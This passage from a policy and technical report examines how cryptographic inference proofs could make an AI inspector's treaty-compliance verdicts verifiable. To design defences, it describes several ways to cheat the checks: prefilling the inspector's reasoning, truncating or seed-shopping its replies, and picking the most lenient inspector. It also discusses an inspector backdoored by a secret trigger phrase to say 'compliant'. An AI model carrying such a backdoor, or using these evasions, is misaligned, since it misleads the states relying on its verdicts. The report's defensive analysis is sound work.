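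Keeping old proofs and logs also helps. If someone finds that a verifier skipped a check, B can run the corrected verifier on every stored proof. If the equations lacked a constraint, A has to prove the old verdicts again with the corrected equations.

### The text that the proof covers

Even if the software is flawless, B has to know exactly which claim it is accepting. A hidden instruction such as "assume unclear entries are harmless" will go unnoticed unless the program around the verifier compares the prompt word for word with the agreed one. Such steps are easy to overlook. In the survey, 9 of the 13 faults in surrounding applications came from passing on data without the necessary checks.

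Sable and FlashProve cover different parts of a run:

| Part of the claim | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | a commitment that anyone can recompute for an open model | a masked commitment |
| Text that the model reads | all of it | all of it |
| Tokens that the model writes | every token, by the exact rule | by default only one; optionally all, by a looser rule |
| Where the reply ends | covered | not covered |
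| Random choice of tokens | covered, with a seed that depends on the client's number | not covered |

FlashProve's default setting is risky for a verdict that includes reasoning. A could write the reasoning in place of the inspector, end it with "I have found no breach, so the verdict is", and then obtain a valid proof that the inspector continued with "compliant". B would have to require either a proof for each token or the optional mode, though the optional mode still leaves A some choice of words.

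The rule for where a reply ends also matters, because many services stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, even if it hasn't finished. If A could choose that number, it could cut the inspector off while its provisional answer was still favourable. A and B therefore have to agree on the limit and treat an unfinished reply as no verdict. A provider could also cut the model's reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it after a few lines. Sable's exact rule would expose an inserted marker, provided the claim treats the marker as the model's own output.

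### Who chooses the random seed

Sable includes a random number from B in the seed, so A can't try seeds until one gives "compliant". But if B can read the logs and the weights are public, B can run the inspector with many numbers and send one that produces "not compliant". This problem doesn't arise in Sable's own setting, where a customer is protected from a provider, because the customer has no reason to want a bad answer.

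A and B can solve it by choosing the seed together:

1. A commits to the logs, and both sides fix the prompt and all the settings.
2. Each side picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it.
3. Both reveal their numbers, and the seed is a hash of the two.

Neither side can choose its number based on the other's. Whoever reveals second could still work out the verdict and refuse to continue, so the agreement has to specify a penalty for refusing. If the logs are hidden from B, A should reveal first, because B can't predict the verdict without them and so gains nothing by refusing.

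An inspector that always picks its highest-scoring token needs no seed, but if its weights are public, A can run it on each draft of A's logs and learn the exact verdict. If the inspector instead samples its tokens using a joint seed, A can learn only the probability of each verdict.

If the inspector returned "not compliant" in 80 percent of runs, A would still pass a single random run one time in five. Taking the majority result of eleven runs, with separate seeds derived from the same joint number, would reduce that chance to about one in 86. The eleven proofs would cost $110 at $10 each, and B would have to insist on seeing all of them.

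### Evidence, tools and other models

A valid proof doesn't show that the logs are true, so A could run 4,000 undeclared chips and leave them out of the logs. If A omits them consistently, committing to the logs early won't expose the omission. B needs evidence from outside the logs, such as electricity use or a visit to the site.

The programs around the model can also cause errors. For example, a program that searches for the word "compliant" would also match "not compliant". B can avoid this by reading the verdict directly. If the inspector works as an agent, A could use a system such as SP1 to prove the inspector's searches, and link those proofs to the inspector's own through a shared commitment to the search results. The verifier must check that link. Two of the faults in the survey arose because a system combined separate proofs incorrectly.

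A proof also doesn't rule out that other models ran. If the agreement approved three inspectors and let A choose among them, A would privately try all three and submit the most lenient verdict. To prevent this, A and B should name the inspector before A prepares its evidence, or require a verdict from each. In continuous monitoring, A might also run an undeclared model alongside the declared ones. Only an independent record of what the computers do could reveal it.

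### Faithful and correct verdicts

A verdict is faithful if the committed model gave it in response to the agreed input, and correct if it matches what A did. A proof of inference can show that a verdict is faithful but not that it is correct, because the equation y = F(W, x, r) also holds for weights that make the inspector careless or biased.

Evidence of correctness has to come from testing. If the inspector caught every breach in 10,000 random test cases, B could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000. That figure applies only to breaches like those in the tests, and A will try to make its own breaches look different. An inspector might also catch most breaches and still favour one side, for example because it treats one country's record-keeping style as more reliable. A and B could check for this by giving it the same case twice and changing only the country.

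Deliberate sabotage is much harder to find. The company that trained the inspector could have taught it to answer "compliant" whenever a secret phrase appears in the logs. With Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary, there are about 7 × 10⁵¹ possible phrases of ten tokens, so testers would have almost no chance of guessing the right one. Publishing the weights would let both sides search for such a trigger, but no known method reliably finds one. Reading the inspector's reasoning may not help either, because the proof shows that the inspector wrote it, but the inspector may have reached its conclusion for other reasons.

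A and B could use two inspectors from rival developers and accept "compliant" only if both agree. If each missed 10 percent of breaches, independently of the other, both would miss only 1 percent. In practice their errors would probably overlap more than this, because developers train their models on similar data. Using two inspectors would also cause more false alarms. If each wrongly accused an honest state 5 percent of the time, at least one would do so in almost 10 percent of cases. People would then have to examine the evidence, so A and B need to agree in advance on who will do this and what they may see.

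They should also agree on how to reopen old cases. If B discovers after three years that the inspector misses a certain kind of breach, the old proofs will still be valid. If A has kept the logs it committed to, it can run a better inspector on them and prove the new verdicts.

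## Proposals to use inference proofs in agreements on AI

Most proposals to enforce AI rules with cryptographic proofs concern which model a company runs or how it trained its models. Few involve an AI that gives verdicts. The proposals differ in how much of a data centre's work would need a proof, and several rely on cost estimates that are out of date since the November 2026 results.

### Certified test scores

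*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, a 2024 paper by Tobin South and colleagues, proposed the certificates of test scores for secret models mentioned earlier. Each certificate includes a hash of the model's weights, so a customer who later doubts an answer can demand a proof that it came from the tested model.

The developer can publish all the answers or prove only the final score. Proving only the score stops competitors from training on the answers, but it can hide a bias. An inspector that judges 95 percent of test cases correctly might be right in 99 percent of the cases about A and 91 percent of those about B.

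At the time, this worked only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters, and the prover's key file was 219 GB. An image decoder with about a million parameters took only 142 seconds, because proving time depends on the number of operations and not directly on the number of weights. Llama 4 Maverick has 1.6 million times as many parameters as that language model. At FlashProve's batch rate, proving one-token answers to 10,000 short questions would take about 26 hours on one H100.

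### Random samples from a data centre's records

Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system for rival states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, hosts the draft. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash all traffic, and the verifier receives only the signed hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the prover takes the matching records into an isolated room, where computers rerun the work and release only an answer in an agreed format. Each side trusts only chips it made itself, so devices from different makers repeat the critical steps and compare results.

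Cankaya tentatively prefers re-execution. The second choice is zero-knowledge proofs, "if and when they mature", which would also cover only a random sample. The draft is undated, so this judgement may come from before or after November 2026. The whole system should cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

The sample rules in the draft allow only approved models and ban certain uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya considers the banned use of an approved model the hardest breach to detect. A proof of inference can't detect it, because that requires reading the text and judging its purpose. Cankaya expects to screen millions of workloads a day with as little manual inspection as possible, so an AI inspector would probably have to do much of the reading. Both sides would want evidence that it ran as agreed.

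### Plan A and a reply to it

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would delay superintelligence until around 2040 and require total transparency about research.

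Lui explains that monitored chips would at first run only permitted models and that verified training would come later. To enforce this, inspectors would remove the fast cables between racks of chips, limit the remaining traffic, erase the chips' memory regularly, and rerun a random sample of the recorded work. Plan A describes zero-knowledge proofs as too expensive.

The online participant who measured a million-fold overhead on tiny models was replying to this judgement. A contributor to Plan A conceded that the plan had overlooked sampling. To avoid proving each token's whole context, the participant suggested that the prover hash the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens and then prove one step by itself. But each false step could carry about 30 kB of hidden data, compared with about two bytes for a false token. If the verifier checked one step in a billion, the prover could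 leak about 30 TB before a check was likely to catch it.

Proofs of whole requests leave far less room for cheating. If a data centre used 0.1 percent of its computing power for proofs at FlashProve's overhead, a cheat could hide at most about 0.2 GB of data in false replies of up to 1,024 tokens before a check would probably catch it. A single training update for a trillion-parameter model would take about 27 GB, even with the strong compression used in one distributed training project. The November results therefore support the participant's conclusion but not the original arithmetic.

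### Proofs of training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to prove that a training run followed a declared plan and stayed within a compute limit:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the data, the architecture and the initial weights.
2. At every training step, the developer hashes six tables of intermediate values per layer. Devices on the network hash the traffic between machines.
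3. An auditor picks steps at random. The developer reloads the weights for each one, repeats the step on its GPUs, and proves that the results match the hashes.

The proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. To limit the computation required, it checks only randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. It could therefore miss a few altered numbers, which might be enough to reverse a verdict but not to hide a much larger training run.

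Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers will accept only a few percent of overhead. They estimate 2 to 10 percent for a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the GPUs have to compute reproducibly. They contrast this with an estimate of about 500,000 times from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The contrast is misleading because their percentage covers only the developer's extra work during training and leaves out the proofs themselves.

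Nobody has built the system. The paper estimates that a working prototype will take about 36 months, and it lists 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which many current models use. The paper's statement that inference proofs had only reached models of about 13 billion parameters was out of date five months later.

### Regulators and approved models

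At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Bing-Jyue Chen, one of ZKTorch's designers, discussed how quickly proofs were becoming more efficient. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes from such work that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years. It also mentions Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype. FlashProve came out less than six months later.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Anthropic thinks regulators could use inference proofs to check that a provider's chips serve approved models. Anthropic also suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast developers advance. At current overheads, a regulator could realistically ask for proofs of only a sample of replies.

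### Proposals for an AI judge

No one seems to have published a design for treaty inspectors to use proofs of inference. The closest proposal comes from Anthropic's researchers. Сизов (2026) quotes two of their examples in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*. A developer might say that a leading cybersecurity model checked its software for vulnerabilities, or a company that a suitable model approved its business plan. In either case, a customer could ask for a proof of that one verdict.

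A's claim that the inspector found it compliant has the same form, but these examples leave out the rules on evidence and random seeds that A and B would also need. Сизов also reports that no lab, including Anthropic, plans to deploy FlashProve.

BlockEden.xyz's *Gensyn's Judge* (2026) describes Judge, a commercial service that the company Gensyn launched in late 2025. Judge gives verdicts from a model the parties agree on in advance, and anyone can check that the model ran on the stated input. Gensyn's software, Verde, makes the arithmetic identical on different chips, so an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI250 give exactly the same result. BlockEden.xyz refers to cryptographic proofs, but the check relies on re-running the computation exactly. Judge would suit A and B if B may read the logs and the weights are public, but it wouldn't help if either has to stay secret.

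One question for future research in *AViD Workshop 2026* is how AI models could analyse confidential data and share only the combined results. One speaker, Koen van der Veen of the nonprofit OpenMined, discussed audits in which the developer keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps its tests secret. A and B would face a similar problem if the inspector's weights and A's logs both had to stay secret.

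| Proposal | What the proofs would show | How much needs a proof | View of cost predates November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | a secret model's test score | every test answer, then single answers on demand | yes |
| Cankaya | which work a data centre did | a random sample | undated |
| Plan A and the reply | that chips ran only permitted models | a random sample | yes |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | that training followed the declared plan | the starting point and a random sample of steps | yes |
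| Anthropic, for regulators | that approved models wrote the replies | a sample, at current overheads | no |
| Anthropic, for a model's approval | that a named model gave a verdict | the single verdict | no |

### Proofs or re-execution

The case for proofs is strongest where neither side trusts the other's suppliers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a handful of companies control the relevant chip designs, and estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years. Cankaya's isolated room also avoids the need for trusted chips, but A has to bring its secrets into a room with equipment that A didn't build.

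A zero-knowledge proof does not require such a room. In another paper, Cankaya estimates that physical isolation could limit leaks from the room to kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, leaking the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but leaking a megabyte of source code would take just over two hours.

Re-executing requests takes far less computation than proving them. For a sample of a million requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need about 108 H100s running continuously, while re-execution would need between one and two. But 108 GPUs are only about 0.1 percent of a data centre with 100,000, so the overhead is no longer a good reason to reject proofs for samples of short texts.

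A better reason to prefer re-execution is that companies serve floating-point models, while FlashProve and Sable prove only integer ones. This makes re-execution more practical for monitoring existing commercial services, but not for an inspector that A and B set up as an integer model.

Re-execution isn't ready either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that no known prototype meets the thresholds it describes as necessary. In a first test of erasing a rack's memory, the engineering company Amodo Design took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 TB untouched.

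Reruns and proofs can share most of their equipment, since both need signed records and random samples. States could start with reruns and add proofs later. Cankaya notes that anyone who forges records today would need forgeries that also hold up against future proofs.

### Training that the proofs don't cover

A proof about one computer provides no evidence about what other computers are running. The AI Futures Project hopes that an agreement could leave as little as 0.1 percent of the world's computing power unmonitored, which is the optimistic end of its estimate. Its team still has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, according to *Additional research for Plan A*. Re-execution has the same limitation, so this is not a reason to prefer either method.

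Declared chips can also do undeclared work between requests. A FlashProve request takes about 0.13 seconds of GPU time to run, so one GPU could handle roughly 665,000 a day. If A declares only 500,000 requests, B should ask what the GPU did for the other quarter of the day. But if A has secretly made its software faster, it could declare all 665,000 and still have time left for training.

Permitted inference can also help hidden training, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. A party to an agreement could generate such text openly, with a valid proof for every word, and then train on it in a small hidden cluster.

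Lui supports work on inference-only verification but warns against relying on it alone. Such verification could help enforce a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allows some training also needs a way to verify that training. The AI inspector could check electricity records or purchase orders for signs of hidden training. A proof of its verdict would be useful, although the proof alone can't reveal the hidden computers.

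### Whether negotiators would accept proofs

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could base an agreement on giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, with no need for futuristic technology. Negotiators know how audits work, and an auditor who notices something odd can ask to see more.

Human inspectors remember what they see, as an article in Lawfare points out. Software can be designed to keep only the agreed result, and both sides can examine all of it before it runs. OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of joint inspection. If Plan A's research transparency came into force, secrecy would matter less, but weights and customers' data would still need protection.

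Negotiators would not need to understand sumcheck, because they would rely on their own cryptographers, who could read the specification and write their own verifier. Those cryptographers would have good reason to be cautious, since many constraints were missing from earlier proof software. A state without such experts would have to trust another state's.

Failed checks may cause more political trouble than the mathematics does. Cankaya points out that a mismatched hash could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If B treats every failure as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse, but if A can always blame a malfunction, the checks won't deter it from cheating. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, couldn't see what anyone could build to solve this.

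Zero knowledge makes the problem harder, because a failed proof tells B almost nothing about the cause. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on steps in which the prover discloses more until the cause is clear. For an AI inspector, the last step might be a joint rerun in an isolated room, so A and B would probably still have to build that room, even if they rarely used it.
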